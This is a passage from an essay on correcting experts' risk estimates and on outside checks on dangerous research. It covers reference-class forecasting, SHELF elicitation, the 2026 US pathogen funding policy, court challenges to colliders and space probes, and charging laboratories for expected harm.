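*Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) gives the example of a railway with an estimated cost of £4 billion. Half of similar railways had overrun their estimates by more than 40%, and 10% had overrun by more than 68%. Investors should therefore add £1.6 billion to the budget if they will accept a 50% chance of an overrun, or £2.7 billion if they will accept only a 10% chance. Roads need additions of 15% and 45% for the same chances of an overrun, according to *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013).

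The right addition also depends on how far planning has gone. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) calculated how much planners should add to their estimates to keep the chance of an overrun at 20%. They needed to add 44% at an early stage of planning but only 14% at the last stage, when the typical estimate was already nearly right. A large addition at that stage would have made the typical estimate much too high.

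Results from Britain, which used the method, are encouraging. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, reports that Britain beat its target for the probability of finishing projects within budget by 12%, whereas the United States fell short by 17%. Other differences between the two countries may explain part of this gap. Beating the target can also be a sign of too much correction. A planner who aims for an 80% chance of staying within budget and succeeds 90% of the time has set aside more money than necessary. But British railway estimates were fairly accurate. The Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* found that costs rose by an average of only 7% between project stages, after planners had made their additions and allowed for contingencies.

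The method has an advantage over testing experts because it relies on recorded overruns, so it doesn't matter whether past planners were honestly optimistic or lied to get approval.

But planners can easily undo the correction by arguing that their project is less risky than the others. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, warns that such adjustments will bring the optimism back unless hard evidence supports them.

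NASA officials argued this way when they dismissed Louis Ullian's reference class of earlier rockets because those rockets had carried no people. Extra care with a crewed vehicle justified lowering his estimate, but not by a factor of thousands.

### Widening the margins

An analyst can also keep a scientist's middle estimate and widen the margin around it. Suppose a laboratory has given 100 ranges that it was 90% sure of, and only 50 contained the true value. If the errors follow a bell curve, the ranges should have been about 2.4 times as wide. The analyst can stretch the laboratory's next range by the same factor. Reference-class forecasting also replaces the planner's range, using the range of outcomes in the reference class, but it moves the middle estimate too.

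Widening all margins by a single factor works badly for extreme errors. In David Bailey's nuclear physics data, 16% of pairs of measurements disagreed by more than two margins. Widening the margins by about 40% would make that share fit a bell curve. On that curve, about 1 pair in 2,000 would disagree by more than five of the original margins, but about 1 in 30 did. An analyst concerned about disasters would therefore need to fit a curve to the large errors in the record, as Shlyakhter did, instead of just stretching a bell curve.

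If the analyst widens ranges using a whole profession's record, the ranges of its well-calibrated members will also become too wide. When a scientist is estimating a very small probability, a wider range usually raises the average risk. This may be the right correction, but the analyst needs a record of comparable estimates to justify it. The errors in old measurements of the speed of light, for example, are a weak guide to the errors in estimates of laboratory leaks.

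### Estimating, discussing and estimating again

Other methods let experts correct one another. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates and reasons, usually anonymously, then read what the others wrote and revise their answers over several rounds. Anonymity should make it harder for a senior scientist to dominate the group.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, uses a meeting instead:

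1. The experts practise stating probabilities.
2. They declare their interests in the outcome and describe the evidence they are relying on.
3. Each expert privately gives a lowest, a highest and a middle value, and the values that mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the probability.
4. The facilitator shows everyone the results, and the experts discuss why they differ.
5. The group agrees on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.
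6. The facilitator explains what the agreed estimate implies, and the experts revise it if that seems wrong.

The second and fifth steps are meant to address motivated reasoning. The imaginary observer lets a scientist submit an estimate without giving up her own opinion. But she still has to judge what an impartial person would think, and people often believe they are already impartial.

Williams and colleagues compared SHELF with the classical model using the same three specialists in motor neurone disease. The specialists were helping to develop a new diagnostic test, and two of them had helped write the grant application for its trial. They answered the ten calibration questions alone, then again as a group. SHELF did best on two of the three measures of accuracy and the classical model on the third. All the combined estimates beat the individual experts on two measures, but on the remaining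 measure one expert did better than the equally weighted estimate.

SHELF had an advantage because the group answered questions its members had already considered, and one panel of three can't establish which method is better. The study does show how they differ. The specialists' answers moved closer together once they discussed them, so the first specialist may have had trouble with the questions about numbers out of 100,000. The classical model gave that specialist no weight, while SHELF gave all three a chance to sort out the problem.

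No method corrected an error that all the specialists shared. On two questions, all three guessed too high, and so did every combined estimate, although discussion brought the middle value closer to the truth. The ranges the group agreed on also tended to be narrower than the other combined ranges, which could mean either that the specialists had learned from each other or that agreeing had made them overconfident.

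Discussion doesn't always bring people's estimates closer together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on catastrophic risks, four months of debate left the two groups' estimates about as far apart as before.

### Hazards without precedent

These methods all rely on a record, and they are weakest where it doesn't cover the hazard. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that good performance on calibration questions might not extend to the target questions. Researchers can rarely check whether it does, because nobody learns the answers to most target questions.

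Analysts try to make the calibration questions as similar as possible to the questions they want answered. Hanea and Nane describe a panel on a parasite that had recently appeared in a new species of oyster. There were no data on that combination, so the calibration questions concerned the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same oyster species. Before asking virologists about an altered virus, an analyst could similarly test them with questions about known viruses and laboratory accidents. But if the alteration makes the virus behave in a completely new way, knowing how its relatives behave may not help.

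Hanea and Nane also see no reason to assume that someone good at one kind of estimate will be good at another. They cite two studies in which experts who did better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to do worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. A disaster often requires several safeguards to fail together, and Ron Fouchier's estimate for influenza research was so low partly because he assumed they would fail independently. A virologist could do well on 20 questions about infection rates and still make that mistake.

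Ten or 20 calibration questions can show whether an expert's 5% and 95% points are roughly right, but not whether an event she gives a one-in-a-million chance is really that rare.

Reference-class forecasting has a similar limit. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) states that the method does not apply to reactors whose designs are radically different from earlier ones. An analyst can choose a broader class, but the estimate then depends on which class they choose. For example, an experiment that makes a virus spread more easily belongs to the class of all work in high-containment laboratories, where infections are rare, and to the much smaller class of experiments of that kind, which has too short a record to give a useful rate.

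For some hazards, the only reference class with enough members is a class of arguments. Ord and colleagues, for example, used the error rates of scientific papers to judge how far to trust a collider's safety report. Such error rates can't show how likely a disaster would be if the report were wrong.

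## Independent reviewers, regulators, courts and liability

Scoring and correcting scientists' risk estimates still leaves the scientists to decide whether to go ahead. Arthur Compton could have known the exact risk of the Chicago reactor and still imposed it on a city that had no say. An external check, meaning review by a person or body with no stake in the activity, could limit moral hazard as well as errors of judgement. The main proposals differ in what they could correct and in how much information the reviewer would have.

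| Check | What it could correct | Who decides | On what information | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate regulator | Moral hazard, motivated reasoning | Officials with no research programme | Applications, inspections, accident reports | It has no power over the riskiest work |
| Biosafety committee | Overlooked hazards | Colleagues and a few outsiders | The scientist's description of the work | The institution wants the grant |
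| National review panel | Motivated reasoning, moral hazard | The funding agency, on the panel's advice | An assessment by the applicant's institution | Scientists don't flag the project |
| Court | Self-interest, weak arguments | A judge | Evidence from both sides | The judge defers or rules too late |
| Liability or insurance | Moral hazard | The laboratory or its funder, facing a price | An estimate of expected harm | The loss exceeds what anyone can pay |

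### Separating promotion from regulation

In 1946, Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission to develop nuclear energy and let it set its own safety rules. In 1974, Congress abolished the commission, giving its research to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy and its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The new commissioners had no research programme to protect, so they had less reason to accept risks on the public's behalf.

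However, Johnson points out that Congress gave the new commission power over commercial nuclear energy but very little over the government's own research. The Department of Energy still regulates itself, so the reform did not cover the kind of case that worries Johnson, in which an agency judges its own experiments.

He thinks self-regulation has worked badly. The department and its predecessors buried radioactive waste in cardboard boxes, let millions of gallons of waste reach groundwater and had people injected with plutonium without their knowledge. But secrecy about nuclear weapons might have kept an outside regulator from preventing some of these failures.

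Johnson also contrasts the standards that agencies apply to others with those they apply to themselves. American regulators often act when a product or pollutant has a 1 in a million chance of killing someone exposed to it. The Department of Energy started its heavy-ion collider after one calculation gave an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the risk of destroying the Earth. The actual risk could have been lower, which weakens the contrast, but a regulator would probably have required a tighter upper bound from a company.

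In the 1990s, members of Congress proposed putting the Department of Energy under outside regulators, but the proposal stalled. A task force of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had supported the idea, saying that it would remove the conflict of interest. The task force also had an interest in the outcome, because it was recommending more power for its own agency.

After the loss of *Columbia* in 2003, the accident investigators urged a similar separation within NASA, with an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and rule on every request to waive them. The authority would be funded by NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for schedules or costs. A manager who wanted to fly despite a known fault would then have to persuade engineers who had nothing to lose from a delay.

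This could slow the gradual acceptance of faults that preceded both shuttle accidents. It is a weaker separation than the one Congress made in 1974, because the engineers would still work for NASA and want it to thrive. Many people who knew the shuttle well enough to join such a body had also come to see its faults as normal.

### Biosafety committees

The National Institutes of Health, the main US public funder of biomedical research, requires American institutions that receive its money for genetic engineering to have a biosafety committee. The committee reviews planned experiments and the laboratory's containment measures. It must have at least five members, two of them from outside the institution, and nobody may help approve their own project.

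A committee member from another laboratory may notice a danger that the scientist has overlooked. She is less likely to correct moral hazard, because her university also benefits from the scientist's grant while its neighbours share the risk. The committee also learns about the work mainly from the scientist proposing it. Safety officers at insect laboratories similarly relied on the lead scientist's advice.

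The current rules cover only work with synthesised or recombined DNA or RNA. They therefore cover a harmless change to a harmless microbe but may not cover growing a deadly natural virus. In August 2026, NIH proposed extending the rules to natural disease agents, toxins and prions, and reducing the paperwork for low-risk research (*Request for Comment*, NIH 2026). It accepted comments until 19 October.

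NIH's (2026) comparison of the old and new rules also lists changes to accident reporting. Institutions would have to report every confirmed or suspected laboratory infection, every release that could endanger the community, and every incident at biosafety levels 3 and 4. Because the new rules would also cover natural pathogens, the reports could supply some of the accident figures that researchers now lack, though they would still depend on workers noticing and admitting accidents.

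### American rules on dangerous pathogens

The US government has issued five policies on risky biological research since 2012. The 2024 policy covered research that others could misuse and experiments that might make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives a disease agent new or stronger harmful properties. He gave officials 120 days to replace the 2024 policy.

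They took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for experiments that have a substantial risk of producing any of seven results and could seriously harm society. The results include making an agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. If an experiment only might produce such a result, the government can fund it after a review:

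1. The lead scientist decides whether her project might produce one of the seven results, and states her answer in writing.
2. If it might, she and a committee at her institution weigh the risks and benefits. The committee must have at least five qualified members with no conflicts of interest.
3. If an agency is considering the project for funding, she and the committee write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk.
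4. A single national review body, whose members must also have no conflicts of interest, studies these documents and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
5. The funding agency decides.

The national body could correct motivated reasoning by the scientist or her university, but only if someone has flagged the danger. The process starts with the scientist's own judgement, and many of the people Greene and colleagues surveyed had never thought about misuse.

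Funding agencies must look for projects that scientists have wrongly declared safe, and the national body may check up to 25% of all declarations that a project is safe, chosen at random, each year. If 1,000 scientists declare their projects safe and 20 are wrong, a check of 250 declarations that makes no mistakes will find about five of the 20, and the agencies would have to find the other 15.

Scientists who break the rules, whether by lying about banned research or by failing to recognise it, can lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The threat should deter lying, but it is unlikely to affect a scientist who is sure her work is harmless. It may also lead others to flag harmless projects to protect themselves. In the Swiss discussions on misuse that Oeschger and Jenal describe, some participants suggested rewarding candour instead, with extra money for projects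 in which scientists examine the security risks of their own work.

The definition of a risky project is also a problem, because scientists need not flag a result that experts would consider "technically possible, but highly unlikely". Critics such as Johnson distrust experts' judgements of unlikely dangers. If an experiment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of creating a virus that goes on to kill 10 million people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths. A scientist could correctly call that result highly unlikely and never send the project for review.

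Scientists disagree about how strict the policy will be. Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control, thinks it could turn out too lax or too strict, according to a report on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026). The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks it is meant to discourage all research on infectious diseases.

The timetable is also unclear, because one section of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, which ended on 17 November 2026, and another gives them 180 days, until 16 January 2027. Universities also have until 16 January to set up their committees. The suspension ordered in 2025 continues until the guidance and the review system are in place. Huxiu puts the number of suspended projects at 40, about half of them on tuberculosis.

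Some research is not bound by these rules. Most work done purely on computers is exempt, even if it involves designing new organisms. Institutions that take no federal money for the life sciences are only encouraged to follow the rules, although a privately funded laboratory can be just as dangerous to its neighbours as a public one. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, describes a similar gap in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

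### An experiment with auditors

The best evidence that a reviewer's independence matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high readings risked losing the client.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half of the plants for the new system and left the rest under the old one. They made several changes at once:

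- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant had met a standard. Plants in the new system also polluted less, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones.

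Because the researchers assigned plants to the two systems at random, differences between the plants can't easily explain these results. But the researchers changed the auditors' assignment, pay and supervision together, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most. A government that only assigned auditors at random might get a much smaller effect.

The experiment's findings also apply better to some laboratory problems than to others. A second inspector can check the first one's airflow measurements or filter tests, but nobody can check in the same way whether a new experiment has a 1 in a million chance of starting a pandemic. Many of the auditors in Gujarat were probably lying to keep their clients, and random checks give people in that position a reason to report what they know. A scientist who underestimates a danger may believe what she says, and random checks can't give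 her knowledge she lacks.

Even so, the results give reason to worry about the new American rules on pathogens. A university appoints the committee that helps write the risk assessment, much as factories in Gujarat chose their auditors. The rules forbid committee members from having conflicts of interest with the research under review, but a member may still depend on the university for her job.

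### Johnson's case for the courts

Johnson proposes that judges review experiments by government agencies when a small error could cause an irreversible catastrophe. A judge has no research programme to protect, can order a laboratory to hand over documents, and hears from opponents who have an incentive to look for mistakes. Johnson notes that the two groups of physicists who assessed the heavy-ion collider exposed weaknesses in each other's arguments, although both thought the collider was safe. He expects real opponents to find more.

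In 1946, an American appeals court barred a coal company from removing the pillars that held up its mine beneath a railway. The judges accepted that a disaster was unlikely, but said that catastrophes "occur at unexpected times and in unforeseen places".

Stopping the federal government is much harder, because people can sue it only where it has consented. One law lets people claim compensation after an injury but not prevent one, and it excludes decisions that involve an official's discretion. Courts have interpreted this exclusion broadly. In one case, a government employee used a winch on a wrecked car during bomb training and injured a police technician who was leaning into the car. The court ruled that the decision to use the winch involved discretion. Another law lets judges overturn arbitrary decisions by agencies, but it is unclear whether it covers experiments.

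Opponents have therefore relied mostly on a law that requires agencies to study a project's environmental effects. A court then asks only whether the agency took a "hard look" at the dangers. An agency that considered the right dangers but badly misjudged them can still pass.

The main lawsuits ended without any judgement on whether the risk was acceptable:

- **Cassini.** In 1997, a group in Hawaii tried to stop the launch of the plutonium-powered probe. The judge found that NASA had considered the possible accidents and health effects carefully, and said the court could not second-guess its expertise.
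- **The heavy-ion collider.** Walter Wagner, whose letter to *Scientific American* had helped to start the public debate, sued in San Francisco in 1999 and in New York in 2000. The New York court dismissed his case on procedural grounds, because he had already filed a similar one. The San Francisco suit did not stop the collider either.
- **The Large Hadron Collider.** Wagner and another plaintiff sued in Hawaii in 2008 over American participation. The judge dismissed the case and wrote that disagreements over policy belonged in the political process.

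These defeats say little about whether the experiments were safe, or about how well judges would assess the danger if the law let them.

### Judging an argument without redoing the physics

A judge can't recalculate how fast a black hole would grow, so Johnson suggests in his 2017 chapter that she examine how scientists reached their conclusion. She would ask who assessed the risk, what they stood to gain, and how their organisation treats dissent. She would also look at the argument itself, because a long one that depends on new theories and many judgement calls leaves more room for bias than a short, simple one.

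A judge would not need to understand physics to ask why claims about the Large Hadron Collider's safety grew stronger from one document to the next, although the later documents relied on the earlier ones. The main study of black holes found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The safety report based on it stated that black holes presented "no conceivable danger". CERN's scientific policy committee then described that report as proof that the collider was safe.

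A judge could also ask about instructions to staff. CERN's chief scientific officer told the *New Yorker* in 2007 that officials were to describe the probability of disaster as zero instead of very small. He reasonably worried that the public would misunderstand "very small", but a judge who learned of the instruction would know not to treat such statements as independent scientific opinions.

Johnson's other test is to compare what scientists say about their own experiments with what they say elsewhere. The physicist Lisa Randall wrote that financial experts had ignored unlikely events before the 2008 crisis and had conflicts of interest. Yet she was confident that physicists could dismiss the danger from black holes. Johnson sees a double standard, and Randall acknowledged some tension. But her two views may be consistent, because physicists have tested their theories far more thoroughly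 than economists have.

Johnson's method can show that an argument is unreliable without showing that the experiment is dangerous. Most experiments at the frontier of physics involve new theories, complicated arguments and experts with something to gain. Suppose one experiment in 1,000 would be disastrous, and these warning signs appear in that one and in 900 of the 999 safe ones. A judge who sees the signs should raise her estimate of the danger only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 901. If she banned every experiment with these signs, she would stop 900 safe ones to prevent one disaster.

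Instead of a ban, she could order a new assessment from people with fewer ties to the laboratory, which would do far less harm if the experiment was safe. This would have suited the heavy-ion collider, which Brookhaven upgraded and kept running past its planned ten years. Johnson says it did so without a new safety assessment.

### Why judges hold back

Judges have given their own reasons for deferring to agencies. In 1987, an appeals court rejected claims by people who said atmospheric nuclear tests had injured them. The court thought judges were "ill-equipped" to evaluate safety decisions made during the tests, and feared that doing so would hamper future ones. Johnson replies that a judge can see that an assessment was hasty or self-interested without understanding the science as scientists do. This answers the concern about competence better than the concern about interference, since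 even a well-informed court could delay work the country needs.

Timing is a problem for both researchers and their opponents. The court ruled on the 2008 lawsuit about two weeks after protons first circulated in the Large Hadron Collider, so if the machine had been dangerous, the ruling could have come too late. A judge can prevent this by halting the work until the case is decided, but then an opponent with a weak case can delay the work for months. Even a short delay may cause a space probe to miss its launch if it needs the planets in the right positions.

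Judges also show biases that Johnson finds in scientists. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) tested 167 American federal magistrate judges and found several common errors, including judging past decisions by their outcomes. They also asked the judges how often higher courts overturned their rulings compared with those of the other judges present. About 88% put themselves in the better half. They can't all be right, whereas most people can be safer than average if a few are much less safe. Judges may still have less personal interest in an experiment than the scientists do, so this evidence weakens Johnson's argument about bias more than his argument about moral hazard.

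Courts also can act only if someone brings a case. The public knew about Cassini before it launched and about the colliders before they ran, but hardly anyone outside the project knew Compton's reactor existed, so nobody could have sued to stop it.

### Charging laboratories for risk

Economists usually deal with moral hazard by making people pay for the harm they may cause. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, propose doing this for dangerous research. The government would either commission an estimate of the risk and charge laboratories accordingly, or require laboratories to buy insurance and let insurers set the price. The research budget would include the charge or premium, and funders would decide whether the science was worth the total cost.

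If a laboratory has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that would kill 10 million people, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year. If society values preventing one death at $1 million, which is low by American standards, the expected harm is $100 million a year. An experiment that costs $5 million a year to run would then have a full cost of $105 million a year. Many funders would reject it, or ask whether a safer experiment could answer the same question.

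The charge would also reward precautions. If better containment halved the risk, the laboratory would save $50 million a year, so the containment would be worth installing if it cost less than that per year. Scientists would still judge scientific merit, but they would have to count the risk to the public as a cost.

Ordinary liability, in which victims sue after an accident, gives a much weaker incentive. In this example, a pandemic would cause $10 trillion in losses. If the university could pay only $1 billion before going bankrupt, its expected payment would be $10,000 a year instead of $100 million, and halving the risk would save it $5,000 a year.

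Compulsory insurance helps, but insurers can go bankrupt too. An insurer that could pay $100 billion would face an expected cost of $1 million a year, still only 1% of the expected harm. Congress limited the nuclear industry's liability in 1957 partly because private insurers were reluctant to cover the worst reactor accidents.

Victims must also be able to show who harmed them. In 1964, a satellite launch failed and the satellite's power supply scattered 2.2 pounds of plutonium-238 through the upper atmosphere. Johnson calculates, by scaling down NASA's estimate for Cassini, that this caused about 152 deaths from cancer. The victims could not sue because nobody can tell their cancers from the many others that occurred anyway.

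A government charge avoids both problems because the laboratory pays it every year, whether or not an accident happens. But someone still has to estimate the risk. In the influenza dispute, Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate was a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a pandemic that would kill about 17 million people. At $1 million a death, one laboratory would pay $1.7 billion a year, which would end the research. Using Fouchier's probability and the same death toll, the charge would be about $500, hardly enough to cover the administrative costs.

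Insurers have a financial reason to estimate risk accurately, since they lose money if they charge too little and lose customers if they charge too much. This works well for car accidents, because insurers can use thousands of claims a year to correct their prices. But an insurer could cover influenza laboratories for decades without a claim and learn almost nothing about whether its price was right.

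### How outside reviewers err

Reviewers often depend on the people they review. CERN has said that half of the world's particle physicists go there for their research, and Johnson describes the other half as their friends and acquaintances. A court or regulator that wants an adviser with no ties to CERN may have to choose someone who knows less about the subject. It could instead pay a qualified physicist to argue that an experiment is dangerous, which would give one expert a reason to look for flaws.

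Putting several people on a panel does not reliably remove their biases. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, reviewed experiments that compared individuals with groups and found that neither was consistently more biased. Their mathematical analysis suggests this is because the difference depends on factors such as the group's size, the strength of its members' bias and, above all, how the group reaches its decision.

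Suppose each of five reviewers has a 60% chance of missing a danger, independently of the others. If the majority decides, the panel will miss it 68% of the time, which is worse than a single reviewer. If each has only a 40% chance of missing it, the panel will miss it 32% of the time, which is better than a single reviewer. And if one reviewer who sees the danger can always convince the rest, even the first panel will miss it only 8% of the time.

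A reviewer can usually convince colleagues of an arithmetic mistake by showing it to them, but will find it harder to convince them that an experiment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster rather than 1 in a million. Panels may therefore be better at finding errors in calculations than at correcting a shared feeling that an experiment is safe. If the reviewers all trained in the same field, they will also tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more reviewers will help less.

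Regulators can also be too cautious. Suppose that an official must rule on 100 projects. Each would save ten lives, but one of them would also cause an accident that kills 500 people, and she can't tell which. The public would be better off if she approved them all, since that would save 1,000 lives and lose 500. But rejecting them all is safer for her, because she would be blamed for the accident and not for failing to save the 1,000 people.

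Critics of the new American policy on pathogens make a similar point. In *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research*, a news report by the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre CIDRAP, an officer of the American Society for Microbiology argues that banning research on detecting, preventing and treating illness is itself a risk. He would rather spend money on safer facilities and better training. His society represents the scientists who would lose funding, so it has a stake too. But the suspended projects give his argument some support, because they include work on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic.

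Officials have less reason to be cautious when the harm would come long after they leave office. The judge Richard Posner, whom Johnson quotes, argued that politicians with limited terms tend to discount unlikely disasters because any damage to their careers would probably come too late to matter. The same official might therefore be too strict about a laboratory leak that could happen next year and too lax about plutonium that could cause cancers in 30 years.
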